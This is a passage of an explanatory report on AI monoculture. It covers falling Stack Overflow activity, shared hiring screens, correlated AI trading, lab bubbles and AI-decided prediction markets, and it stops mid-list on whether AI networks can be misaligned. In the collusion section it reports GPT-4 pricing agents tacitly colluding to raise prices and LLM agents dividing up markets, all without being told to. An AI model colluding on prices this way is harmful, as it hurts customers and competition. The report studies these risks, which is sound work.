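Nobody has measured the elasticity that collapse depends on. At a value of 4, a 10% fall in the reward for learning would cut effort by about a third, which is a very strong response. Kallel and El Louadi expect the elasticity to be lower among doctors, lawyers and engineers, who have licences and reputations to protect, and higher where people learn only to finish a task.

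The best-known evidence that people contribute less to shared knowledge comes from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions in public. *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the number of new questions each month.

| Month | New questions |
|---|---|
| March 2014, the peak | 207,169 |
| November 2022, when ChatGPT launched | 109,120 |
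| December 2024 | 17,915 |
| December 2025 | 4,166 |
| September 2026 | 969 |

The count leaves out deleted questions. Older questions have had more time to be deleted, so the true decline is probably steeper.

The monthly total had nearly halved before ChatGPT launched, so AI did not cause all of the decline. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates a faster decline to June 2020. A 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, discussed by Kallel and El Louadi, gives a better estimate of AI's effect. It compared Stack Overflow with similar sites and with places where access to ChatGPT was restricted, and found that activity fell by about a quarter in the first six months after the launch. AI has probably had a larger effect since then, as the share of programmers using AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we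 look forward* (2026).

Public knowledge may be losing less than the drop in questions suggests, because many beginners' questions already have good answers. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used an AI model to sort a sample of questions about the programming language Python by difficulty. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the total before ChatGPT to 7% three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. The drop in basic questions was concentrated in subjects that Stack Overflow already covered heavily.

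Han and colleagues conclude that complex knowledge persists, but they report shares of a rapidly shrinking total. If the same shares held across the whole site, advanced questions would have fallen from about 16,000 a month to about 2,200. Basic questions would have fallen more steeply, from about 36,000 a month to under 300.

The people who answer questions have also changed. Kim, Vitale and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production*, followed users for a year before and after ChatGPT's launch. After the launch, people who had mostly asked questions asked fewer and answered more. Their answers became more similar to ChatGPT's, and askers accepted a smaller share of them. Established answerers posted less, though askers accepted more of what they did post. A University of Auckland study of 24,304 contributors, reported in The News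 International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026), found that those with high reputations were withdrawing at an accelerating rate.

These answers are direct but limited evidence for part of the loop in the second model. If people post text that resembles an AI's output, later models may train on it as if it were independent human knowledge. Stack Overflow banned AI-generated posts soon after ChatGPT's launch, but enforcement was imperfect. The study doesn't show whether any later model became less accurate as a result.

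Other sites don't all show the same pattern. Kim and colleagues review earlier research that found Wikipedia lost more readers and edits on articles that overlapped with ChatGPT's answers. But on Reddit, newcomers posted more in forums about factual subjects.

A fall in public questions also doesn't prove that people are learning less. Programmers may work just as hard on a problem in a private chat and never publish the solution. In a post quoted by Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026), Stack Overflow's head of community says that critics confuse a change in how people access knowledge with the disappearance of knowledge. The company has an interest in that view, but Kallel and El Louadi also warn that public reasoning may have moved to private chats and internal company pages.

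For everyone else, knowledge that stays in a private chat is nearly as inaccessible as knowledge that nobody produced, but the two problems need different remedies. If people have stopped learning, they need a reason to start again. If they are still learning but no longer publish, an assistant could offer to turn each solved problem into a public note, with the user's permission and a record of what the user had tested. Public counts of questions can't show which of these is more common. The companies that run the assistants are better placed to find out because they have the chat records.

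## What happens when many employers use one screening system

The company that runs a shared system often holds the best evidence about its effects. One vendor of screening software gave its records to outside researchers, so hiring is the best-measured case of monoculture. Critics worry that employers who share a screening system will hire worse people and all reject the same applicants.

### A better ranking and worse hires

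Suppose two hospitals each want to hire one nurse from the same three candidates, who are worth 2, 1 and 0 to either hospital. The hospitals hire in random order, and each takes the highest remaining candidate in its ranking. A hospital can make its own ranking, which puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, or buy a vendor's ranking, which does so 60% of the time. The vendor sells every customer the same ranking.

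Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, proved that a more accurate shared ranking can leave both employers worse off. One of their models gives the probability of any particular ranking as:

probability = φ⁻ᵈ / Z

Here d is the number of pairs of candidates in the wrong order, φ (phi) measures accuracy, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. If φ is 2 for the hospitals' own rankings and 2.174 for the vendor's, a hospital's hire has the following average value.

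| This hospital uses | Other hospital uses its own ranking | Other hospital uses the vendor's |
|---|---|---|
| Its own ranking | 1.241 | 1.229 |
| The vendor's ranking | 1.277 | 1.236 |

Each hospital does better with the vendor's ranking whether or not the other buys it, so both buy it. Their hires are then worth 1.236 on average, less than the 1.241 they would have averaged if neither had bought it.

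The vendor's ranking helps whichever hospital hires first, raising the average value of its hire from 1.429 to 1.472. But the second hospital takes the runner-up from the same list, and the average value of its hire falls from 1.054 to 1.000. With its own ranking, the second hospital would have judged the two remaining candidates afresh. For the same reason, a committee hiring two people in this model does better if it ranks the candidates again before making its second choice.

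The loss in this example is less than half a per cent, and it occurs only if the vendor's ranking puts the best candidate first between about 59.3% and 60.5% of the time. With a less accurate vendor, at least one hospital would do better to keep its own ranking, and with a more accurate one, both would gain from sharing. Kleinberg and Raghavan found a loss of about 4% in another example, and they also describe models in which sharing does no harm. Their result is important mainly because the loss can occur while the vendor's system is working as well as it ever does, without a breakdown or an unexpected shock.

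The loss can be much larger when there are many employers. *Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a market with a fixed number of jobs, in which each employer scores an applicant at their true value plus a random error. An applicant gets a job if at least one of these scores clears the pass mark, which settles at the level that fills all the jobs.

Suppose half the applicants are strong and half are weak, and there are enough jobs for half of all applicants. A strong applicant is equally likely to get any score from 100 to 300, and a weak one any score from 0 to 200.

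| How employers score applicants | Pass mark | Strong applicants who get jobs | Weak applicants who get jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| All share one score | 150 | 75% | 25% |
| 2 employers, separate scores | 182 | 83% | 17% |
| 5 employers, separate scores | 199 | 97% | 3% |
| 10 employers, separate scores | 200 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

With separate scores, a strong applicant who does badly with one employer can still do well with another. Weak applicants get extra chances too, but they can't score above 200, and the pass mark rises towards that level. Peng and Garg proved that as the number of employers grows, only the best applicants get jobs, if very large errors are rare enough. In later work they found the opposite when very large errors are common, because an applicant's highest score then mostly reflects luck.

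These results also assume that separate employers make independent errors. Real employers often read the same résumés and share the same prejudices, and software from different companies may also make the same mistakes, as language models do.

### One vendor's records

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed records from pymetrics, a vendor whose software screened about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played short online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each job, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish at least 50 of the employer's current staff from other people who had played the games. The model then decided whether to recommend each applicant, and on average 41.8% got no recommendation. The researchers think that employers, who made the final decisions,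 rarely considered anyone the model had not recommended.

The researchers call it systemic rejection when an applicant fails every screen. Among people who applied to four positions, 10% failed all four, and among those who applied to ten, 4% failed all ten. If every position had rejected 41.8% of applicants independently, these figures would have been about 3% and 0.02%. The researchers' own benchmark, which also assumes independent rejections but uses each position's actual rejection rate, was significantly lower than the observed rate too.

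Some employers used exactly the same model, but few applicants were screened by the same one at two employers. More often, different models used the same evidence, because pymetrics kept each person's game results and reused them for 330 days. Someone who played badly once could have those results used in every application they made through pymetrics during that time.

To test whether applying more widely would help, Bommasani and colleagues simulated the results that 939 randomly chosen applicants would have received from 495 of the models. Every applicant passed at least 52. Because real people don't apply for every job, the researchers also ran a simulation limited to positions that shared applicants with the ones each person had actually applied for. It then took about 25 applications per person before fewer than 0.1% of people were rejected everywhere, compared with 10 if the models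 had judged independently. Passing a screen only put an application in front of a recruiter, so getting an interview could take many more applications.

Across all positions, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants. That gap passes the usual US test, which flags a group for scrutiny if its recommendation rate is less than four fifths of the highest group's rate and the difference is statistically significant. But when the researchers tested each position separately, 10.6% of positions failed the test for Black applicants, and those positions received about a quarter of Black applicants' applications. An audit that pools all of a vendor's customers can miss these disparities.

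### A shared screen or weaker applicants

Bommasani and colleagues conclude that relying on one vendor makes outcomes more uniform. But some applicants may be weaker for every job, and even independent screens would reject them repeatedly. Suppose 12% of applicants fail any given screen 90% of the time, while the other 88% fail it 35% of the time. The overall rejection rate is still about 42%. If each screen judged these applicants independently, about 9% would fail four screens out of four and about 4% would fail ten out of ten. Those figures are close to the observed ones, although the screens in this example share no errors. Researchers face a similar problem when they try to tell whether language models are alike or the questions are hard.

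The researchers acknowledge that they had no separate measure of applicants' quality. Poor results in the games could reflect a real weakness or a mistake that all of pymetrics' models shared. The simulation doesn't show which, because someone who passes 52 of 495 screens still fails nearly 90% of the time.

The result for ten applications is also less certain than the result for four. Only 522 people applied to ten positions, compared with 35,712 who applied to four, so 4% is about 21 people. People who find work usually stop applying, so the group with ten applications may include an unusually large share of people whose earlier applications failed. The simulation avoids this second problem because it sampled from all applicants, but it can't show whether the people who often failed were weak candidates.

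For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed a 2022 experiment in which Patrick Kline and colleagues sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large US companies. Systemic rejection was about as common as it would be if the companies had decided independently. But the applicants were fictitious, and Kline's team had designed their résumés to be about equally appealing, so there were few weak applicants for every company to turn down. Systemic rejection might have been more common among real applicants, even if human recruiters had judged them separately. The reanalysis also treated different résumés as one applicant if they shared a name and certain other details, because few résumés were sent to more than one position.

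Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, told Smith (2026) in *Q&A*, "There is no causal evidence in our paper." The records do show that an applicant's results with this vendor were correlated, so a second or third application was worth less than the applicant might have expected. To find out how much of that correlation came from sharing a vendor, researchers would need to see how the same real people fared with several vendors or with separate human recruiters.

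### Passing a screen and getting a job

Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that monoculture does not necessarily leave more people without work. Raghavan also co-wrote the 2021 paper on shared rankings. The 2026 paper responds to earlier work by Bommasani's group and does not discuss the pymetrics records.

If 100 people want 90 jobs, ten of them will not get one, however employers rank them. A candidate rejected by one employer can still get a job at another, even if both use the same ranking. When the first employer hires the top candidate, the runner-up becomes the next employer's first choice.

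Hedden and Raghavan illustrate this with two firms that hire in turn from three candidates, A, B and C. Suppose nothing is known about the rankings, so every order is equally likely. If the firms share a ranking, C goes without a job in the two of the six possible orders that put C last, or one third of the time.

If each firm has its own ranking, there are 6 × 6 = 36 possible pairs of rankings. C can miss out in two ways:

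- Firm 1 ranks A first (2 of its 6 orders), and Firm 2 ranks B above C (3 of its 6 orders). This accounts for 2 × 3 = 6 pairs.
- Firm 1 ranks B first (2 orders), and Firm 2 ranks A above C (3 orders). This accounts for another 6 pairs.

C therefore misses out in 12 of the 36 cases, which is again one third. The same is true of A and B.

The chances are equal because random rankings contain no information about the candidates. When rankings contain information, sharing one can change who misses out. In the earlier example, one of the three nurses always goes without a job. The best nurse misses out 11.6% of the time when each hospital uses its own ranking, and 12.7% of the time when both use the vendor's.

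The argument also applies to groups. A single algorithm is more likely to be biased against a particular group than 90 different algorithms are to all share that bias. But with separate algorithms, someone whom every algorithm ranks second may still go without a job if each employer's first choice is a different person. Hedden and Raghavan conclude that either arrangement could be worse for a particular group, depending on the algorithms' biases. They add that bias may be easier to find and correct when there is only one algorithm.

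Monoculture can benefit some applicants. In Peng and Garg's model, anyone whose shared score clears the pass mark gets an offer from every employer they applied to, so everyone who finds a job gets their first choice. Extra applications don't improve anyone's chances under monoculture. They do when employers judge separately, which favors people who can submit more of them. US college applicants who submitted 15 or more applications were 2.5 times as likely as others to have attended a private high school.

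The two sides are partly measuring different things. Shared screening can increase the number of people who pass no screen without increasing the number who have no job. Suppose two screens each pass half of all applicants. If their results are independent, 25% of applicants fail both, but if their results are identical, 50% do. The total number of passes is the same, but fewer people get them when the results are identical. In the hiring study, the pass mark was fixed, so it didn't fall when the same people kept failing. Employers could still have filled every job from the people who passed.

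Researchers disagree about whether passing a screen has value in itself. In an unpublished paper, Kathleen Creel, a co-author of the hiring study, argues that applicants have a chance at a job only if a human will consider their application. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a sports team that misses the playoffs still had a chance of winning the championship when the season began. They accept that an interview can provide practice and encouragement, but think this is usually worth little to someone who doesn't get the job.

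A count of jobs at one moment also doesn't show how long each person goes without work. If a shared system keeps rejecting the same people, it could turn many short spells of unemployment into fewer long ones, which do more harm to the people affected. Hedden and Raghavan reply that a good algorithm would consider new qualifications and recent work. They also say that separate employers could reject the same people just as consistently, particularly if their combined judgements are accurate. The pymetrics records can't settle this because they don't show who was eventually hired.

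A shared screening system may also affect how many jobs are filled. Baek, Bastani and Chen (2025), in *Strategic Hiring under Algorithmic Monoculture*, show that employers with a shared ranking can all pursue the same top candidates, leaving some jobs unfilled and other applicants without an interview. Employers and applicants both do better if employers spread out their interviews. But an employer generally can't tell from its own past hiring which candidates are most in demand, so the platform would have to provide that information.

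### What employers fail to learn

Hedden and Raghavan think the loss of information is a stronger objection than exclusion. One part of that loss is the fresh judgement that the second hospital gave up. The other part is a loss of exploration, where exploration means trying uncertain options partly to learn about them. They consider this perhaps the most compelling objection of all.

As in the simulated job markets, employers who all rely on one record can give up on a good kind of candidate after a few unlucky early results. If they keep separate records, the mistake lasts only if every record starts badly. Suppose a single record leads to a lasting mistake 20% of the time. Three separate records that start from the same evidence would all lead to that mistake only 0.8% of the time (0.2³), so someone who later compared them could nearly always identify the better option. Hedden and Raghavan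 proved a general version of this for long series of choices between two options.

Each candidate can take only one job, so most employers must look further down the list and explore to some extent. Hedden and Raghavan simulated this with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring. Employers who began with separate evidence still hired better people and collectively learned more about which candidates were best than employers who began with the same evidence.

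A single system could recover much of this information by collecting a separate score from each employer and giving all of them the average. In another simulation, with 1,000 candidates, the typical error in one score was half as large as the typical difference in candidates' quality. Averaging ten scores reduces the error from 0.5 to 0.16 of that difference if the errors are independent, but only to 0.26 if they have a correlation of 0.2.

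Hedden and Raghavan's simulation used independent errors. The combined system hired the best people, separate systems hired people who were almost as good, and ordinary monoculture hired worse ones. When they added a combined system to the simulation of repeated hiring, it chose much better people than separate systems did and revealed about as much about who was best.

But a combined system needs separate judgements. Employers might stop making their own once they could buy the average, and asking every hiring manager for an opinion could defeat the purpose of using software. Combining several models that all rely on the same game results would add little. Hedden and Raghavan also doubt whether such a system is practical.

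They expect competition to limit the damage, because an employer can profit by finding good people whom the shared system overlooks. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) supports this. According to Hedden and Raghavan, when each employer chooses its own method, the outcome for employers is always at least half as good as the best possible one, and usually much better. That guarantee still allows a large loss, but the earlier paper concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in such markets.

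Competition gives employers less reason to try uncertain candidates, because an employer who hires one is the one harmed if it goes badly, while everyone who uses the shared record learns from the result. Bana advises employers to let some applicants past the screen, ideally at random, and see how they do. This would also supply the measure of quality that was missing from the hiring study. If people who had failed many screens did well once hired, that would be evidence that the screens had wrongly rejected them.

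## How markets fail when traders use similar AI

Traders can profit from other people's mistakes much faster than employers can, by buying whatever looks too cheap and selling it when the price recovers. Shared errors should therefore be less likely to last in a financial market than in hiring. They can still persist if nearly everyone makes the same mistake, or if the traders who notice it run out of money.

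### What a price combines

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that prices let people act on knowledge that no single person has. In his example, if a tin mine closes or someone finds a new use for tin, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it without needing to know why it has become scarce.

Prediction markets, where people bet on future events, make the aggregation easy to see. A typical contract pays $1 if an event happens and nothing if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the event is 70% likely gains on average by buying at 60 cents, and buying pushes the price up. Once traders with opposing views have finished buying and selling, the price is a rough estimate of the event's probability. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (Kota, 2026) cites research finding that, across five US presidential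 elections, these markets were closer to the result than polls 74% of the time.

Unlike a vote, a price gives more weight to people who stake more money. Traders who are often wrong lose money and influence, so a price can be more accurate than a plain average of opinions. This works only if traders bring different information and those who are right can afford to wait for the price to correct. Suppose a share is worth $50 but trades at $60. A trader can sell it short, which means borrowing the share, selling it and planning to buy it back for less. If the price first climbs to $80, the trader is down $20 and may have to buy the share back at a loss, even though they judged its value correctly. That purchase pushes the price even further from $50.

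If traders use AI models that share errors, the opinions of thousands of traders may be only as informative as a few independent ones. Traders who follow similar models may also hold the same positions, and then they will all need cash at the same time.

### Forced selling in real markets

The clearest case of similar models causing losses came before today's AI assistants. In the second week of August 2007, several hedge funds that used statistical models to choose shares lost large sums within three days, although the broad US stock market rose on the first two. Amir Khandani and Andrew Lo investigated the losses in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* They couldn't see the funds' trades, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same general kind, which bought shares that had just done badly and sold short those that had just done well.

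The simulated strategy lost 6.85% from Tuesday to Thursday, though its returns had typically varied by only about 0.5% a day the year before. A fund with eight dollars of positions for each dollar of its own capital would have lost about a quarter of that capital. On Friday the strategy gained 5.92%. Khandani and Lo proposed this explanation:

1. Many funds had found similar patterns in the same historical data, so they held similar positions, often with borrowed money.
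2. At least one large fund had to sell quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losses elsewhere.
3. Its sales pushed down the prices of shares that the other funds owned, and its purchases pushed up those they had sold short.
4. The other funds reached their loss limits and closed their own positions, which caused further losses.

Friday's rebound supports this account, since prices would probably have stayed down if the models had valued the shares wrongly. A network can therefore fail because its members act alike, even when their shared judgement is sound.

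The effect of forced selling depends heavily on the number of funds involved. Suppose each fund has invested $10 million of its own capital and $40 million of borrowed money in the same shares, and lenders limit its holdings to five times its capital. Bad news lowers the share price by 2%, so each fund loses $1 million. Its capital falls to $9 million, and its limit falls to $45 million. Its shares are now worth $49 million, so it must sell $4 million of them. If every $50 million of sales lowers the price by another 1%, one fund's sales lead to smaller and smaller rounds of selling.

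| Funds holding the same shares | Total fall in price | Loss of each fund's capital |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 10% |
| 10 | 3.2% | 15% |
| 20 | 6.5% | 29% |

Every fund in the table has the same holdings and the same debt. A manager who tested the fund's own portfolio against a 2% shock would find a loss of about 10%, but could not find the larger figures without knowing what everyone else held.

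Machines can produce the same kind of spiral within minutes. On 6 May 2010, according to a report by two US regulators, the SEC and the CFTC, a large investor used a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program's target was to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then began reselling them to one another. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings.

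That trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster, even though few new buyers had appeared. The contract fell more than 5% in under five minutes, and the prices of some individual shares briefly dropped to a penny. The futures price began to recover after the exchange paused trading for five seconds.

Andrei Kirilenko and colleagues later studied the records of every trade in the contract, from more than 15,000 accounts. Sixteen of these belonged to high-frequency traders, whose software kept trading in its usual pattern as prices fell, and this left the market short of buyers. The cause of the crash is still partly disputed, because US authorities later said that fake orders from a trader in London had contributed.

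Real markets failed in both episodes, but the programs involved followed fairly simple rules. The episodes show that similar automated strategies can cause forced selling, but they are not evidence that language models have done so. The trouble in 2010 also came from an interaction between two different kinds of program, so a check for identical software would have missed it.

### Bubbles in the laboratory

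In a bubble, people pay more for an asset than it is worth because they expect to sell it for even more. Economists can rarely prove that a price in a real market is too high, so in 1988 Vernon Smith, Gerry Suchanek and Arlington Williams created an asset whose value everyone could calculate. In one version, it paid an average of 24 cents after each of 15 rounds of trading and was worthless afterwards. It was therefore worth $3.60 at the start (15 × $0.24), and its value fell by 24 cents each round. In 14 of 22 experiments, prices rose far above the asset's value and then crashed. Experienced traders produced fewer bubbles, but still some.

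Older language models mostly kept prices close to an asset's value. *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025) compared markets of 20 copies of one model with 19 markets of people, all trading an asset with a constant value of 14. The average squared gap between price and value was 0.5 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 0.8 for GPT-4o and 26 for GPT-3.5. For the average price in the human markets it was 430, so that price typically missed the value by about 21. In three markets where six models traded together, prices stayed near 14 in two and a bubble formed in the third.

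Later models have been less predictable. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, gave 15 models the task of forecasting a share price, using an experiment that Cars Hommes and colleagues had run with people in 2008. Six forecasters took part in each market, and their average forecast for the next period set the current price:

price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

The 3 is the average dividend, and 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is the asset's true value. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is 98, so a mistaken forecast nearly comes true when everyone shares it. The researchers counted it as a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods.

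| Forecasters | Markets with a bubble |
|---|---|
| Six people | 83% |
| Six copies of o3, o3-mini, OLMO-Think or Qwen3-14B | 100% |
| Six copies of Qwen3-32B | 40% |
| Six copies of any of the other ten models | 0% |
| Six different models | about 50% |

Only two of the models in the mixed market formed bubbles in markets where every forecaster was the same model. The others had to join in for prices to rise so far, and the scoring rewarded them for it. Forecasters earned up to 1,300 points a period for predicting the price, not the value, and nothing if they missed by 7 or more. If five keep forecasting 80 and the sixth forecasts 60, the price is about 76. The five then earn roughly 850 points each, and the sixth earns nothing even though 60 is the correct value.

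Saxena and colleagues saw this adaptation when they placed one stronger model among five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both Gemini-3-Flash and GPT-5 Mini began by forecasting 60 and then switched to following the trend. Gemini predicted the others' forecasts and earned 536 points a period, compared with 388 for the Qwen copies, but it made the price swings sharper. GPT-5 Mini blended the trend with the true value for longer. It calmed the market but earned only 320 points. An investor would have chosen Gemini, so competition could favour the model that makes prices less stable.

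These results complicate the case against monoculture. Markets with only Gemini-3-Flash traders were perfectly stable. In markets that mixed models, the outcome depended on chance, and some bubbles formed after 25 calm periods. But the instructions gave the traders everything they needed to calculate the true value (3/0.05 = 60), which nobody can do for a real company. If every model arrived at the same wrong value, the market would be just as calm, and nobody would trade against the error.

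### Less herding than people

Copying earlier choices, as people do in the cascade model, is less attractive in a market because earlier purchases have already raised the price to reflect what those buyers knew. People sometimes copy anyway. To test whether language models do too, economists at the US Federal Reserve used them as the traders in an experiment first run on financial professionals. Each trader received a private clue about an asset's value and saw what others had done.

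Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, found that AI agents relied mostly on their private information. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) reports that the agents followed it 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for human professionals. Cascades appeared in 0% to 9% of the agents' decisions and about 20% of the professionals'. Hansen and Lee suggest that wider use of AI advice could lead to fewer bubbles driven by herding. However, they could also induce the agents to herd when herding was the best choice, and they found signs that the agents had inherited human biases.

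This is good evidence that language models don't necessarily copy a crowd. But traders in the experiment received separate clues, while real traders who use the same model to read the same news may get the same clue. They would then all buy together, even though each was following private information. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* points out that no experiment has tested whether AI agents herd more when markets are under stress, when herding would matter most.

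### Collusion without an agreement

Competing sellers can fail their customers by acting alike, even if none of them makes a mistake. Suppose two shops sell the same item to 100 customers a day. The item costs each shop £6, and customers will pay up to £10. If both shops charge £10, each sells 50 and makes a profit of £200 a day. A shop that cuts its price to £9 takes every customer and makes £300, but only until the other responds. If a price war then drives both prices down to £6, neither makes a profit. Two shops that foresee this may keep charging £10 without discussing it, which economists call tacit collusion.

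Simple learning programs can discover this strategy by trial and error. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) notes that such programs often need long training and that competitors may be able to exploit them. A language model needs no special training and can take instructions in ordinary English, so a shop could use one immediately.

Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer tested pricing agents that ran on GPT-4 in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024). Each agent set prices for one firm, saw the history of prices and its own profits, and wrote notes for its next turn. The agents couldn't communicate, and nobody told them to collude, but they soon charged more than competing firms would. Agents whose instructions warned against undermining profits charged more than agents whose instructions mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually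 increases sales. A manager could easily write the first kind of instruction without intending collusion. In a related simulation, described in *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents chose how much of several products their firms would sell, and they divided up the market between them.

Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji simulated collusion among traders who know something about an asset's value. If the traders compete, they trade aggressively until the price reflects what they know. If they all hold back, each earns more, but everyone else learns less from the price. Trading programs that learned by trial and error ended up holding back, in two different ways.

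When there was little random trading, the programs learned to punish any program that traded aggressively. If the price showed that one had done so, the others traded aggressively too for a while, which wiped out its gain. When prices were noisier, the programs learned badly instead. If an aggressive trade lost money through bad luck, the program rated it poorly and stopped trying it, much as employers gave up on good candidates after a few unlucky hires. Because all the programs learned in the same way, they abandoned the same profitable trades. Dou, Goldstein and Ji call this collusion through "artificial stupidity". Better software might not make this mistake, but it could also be better at punishing aggressive trades.

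Some evidence comes from real markets, though it doesn't involve language models. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations after pricing software became widely available in 2017. In places with two or three stations, profit margins rose only if all of them had adopted the software. The researchers had to infer adoption from changes in how each station set prices, but the pattern is hard to explain if the software only helped each station cut costs.

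### What regulators have measured

Regulators worry most about crowded positions. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* that advanced AI trading could lead firms to take increasingly correlated positions and act alike under stress. The warnings became more frequent in 2026. In March, the committee expected risks to rise, "potentially rapidly", and asked for more work on AI agents in payments and markets (Bank of England, *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026*, 2026). In April, the bank said its simulations would focus on herding that could amplify a sell-off (Reuters, *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system*, 2026).

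Bank of England officials have raised several hypothetical risks from AI agents in financial markets. In June, deputy governor Sarah Breeden said that agents reacting in unison might require new regulation (Constantin 2026, *Bank of England's Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). By November, committee member Jonathan Hall had also raised concerns about collusion (Jakubowski 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Later that month, the committee examined what could happen when many agents respond to similar information (Business Quarter 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*).

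The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates financial authorities internationally. Its report *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) found little empirical evidence that correlations caused by AI were affecting markets. But only a few of the authorities it surveyed, across 19 jurisdictions, collected data that could reveal such correlations. Fewer than half of the respondents gathered AI monitoring data every year, and none did so more often. There was no direct measure of how firms' models interact, so the FSB suggested indirect ones, such as the number of firms using each popular model.

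The available figures show some concentration among AI suppliers. In a 2024 survey of UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, the three most common suppliers of AI models accounted for 44% of the model suppliers that firms named. Only 2% of AI uses involved fully autonomous decisions. Adoption has changed since then, and the regulators have run another survey, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (Bank of England, 2026). A shared supplier is only a rough sign of shared trades, because two banks may use the same model to summarise emails.

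The International Monetary Fund reported in October 2024 that exchange-traded funds run with AI replaced their holdings about once a month, whereas other actively managed share funds took more than a year. A working paper by Qiang Cheng and colleagues, which the FSB cites, linked ChatGPT outages to changes in share trading volume and in how much prices varied. That suggests some investors were already relying on ChatGPT by 2024. It doesn't show that they were making the same trades, since half of them could have been buying what the other half sold.

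Cyber risk is a more pressing concern for the FSB than crowded trades. In August 2026 its chair, Andrew Bailey, called it the most immediate worry about the newest models and stressed the resilience of technology suppliers that many firms share (FSB, 2026). An attack on a common supplier could disable many firms at once, even if their trading strategies were completely different. In October the FSB published 12 sound practices for financial institutions that use AI (Lai, 2026, *FSB releases guidance for responsible AI adoption*).

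Simulations can't make up for the missing data. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) studies simulated agents in simplified financial settings, and its results are not forecasts of real crises, according to the paper. The bubble experiments by Saxena's group left out debt, loss limits and the size of the crowd, and the mechanism that caused the damage in 2007 depended on all three.

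### When AI decides who won the bet

AI traders can use prediction markets too, but no one has a reliable count of them because an account doesn't show whether a person, a simple script or a language model operates it. AI can also decide how a question resolves, meaning whether the event happened and who gets paid. If that decision is wrong, traders who predicted the outcome correctly lose their bets.

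The large prediction markets still rely on people for difficult cases. At Kalshi, staff check the outcome against sources named in advance. At Polymarket, someone proposes an answer and puts down a deposit, and the answer stands unless another person challenges it within a set period. People challenge about 1.5% of answers, and a challenge can lead to a vote. Kota tested whether three models, from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta, could decide the outcomes of 1,189 Kalshi questions that had already resolved.

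The best single model was right 82.4% of the time, and a majority vote of the three models was right 82.9% of the time. The vote would have been right about 91% of the time if the models' errors had been independent, but the correlations between them ranged from 0.53 to 0.69. The errors were correlated partly because the study gave all three models the same search results. When asked whether the actor Glen Powell would host *Saturday Night Live*, all three wrongly answered no because none of the ten sources mentioned that he had.

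Accuracy appeared to fall to 76% when the models debated, but most of the gap must come from some other difference between the two tests. Only 88 of 3,567 answers changed during the debates, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right, so the models' first answers must have been almost as inaccurate as their last ones. The paper's counts therefore don't support Kota's explanation that confident models talked others out of correct answers.

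Kota proposes settling a question automatically only when the models agree and are highly confident, and leaving the rest to people. The automatic decisions covered 47% of the questions and were 97.9% accurate. About one in fifty would still be wrong, and traders might learn to predict which. A trader who used the same model as the resolver could have discovered that it would miss Powell's appearance and bet against an event that had already happened. The price would then reflect the resolver's expected answer instead of the likelihood of the event.

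## Whether a network can be misaligned when its members are not

Even without AI, a group can do something that every member opposes. Suppose the three members of a hospital board agree to open an extra flu ward only if the winter will be severe, nurses are available and the budget can cover it. Each member doubts a different condition.

| | Severe winter? | Nurses available? | Budget can cover it? | Open the ward? |
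|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Second member | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third member | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority on each condition | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by the board's own rule |

If the board votes on the conditions one at a time, each passes by two votes to one and the ward opens, although all three members think it should stay shut. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit used cases like this to argue that a group can have beliefs and aims of its own. The board may still be right, since on each condition two of its three members agree with it.

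Some AI researchers make a bolder claim about AI agents, programs that use a model to plan and carry out tasks. They argue that many agents could each do what its user wants and still form a system with abilities that none of them has, or one that pursues an end nobody chose. Discussions of this claim often mix up three problems:

- A group can hold an inaccurate belief, as the flu analysts did when they all relied on one assistant's low forecast. A better forecast would solve the problem.
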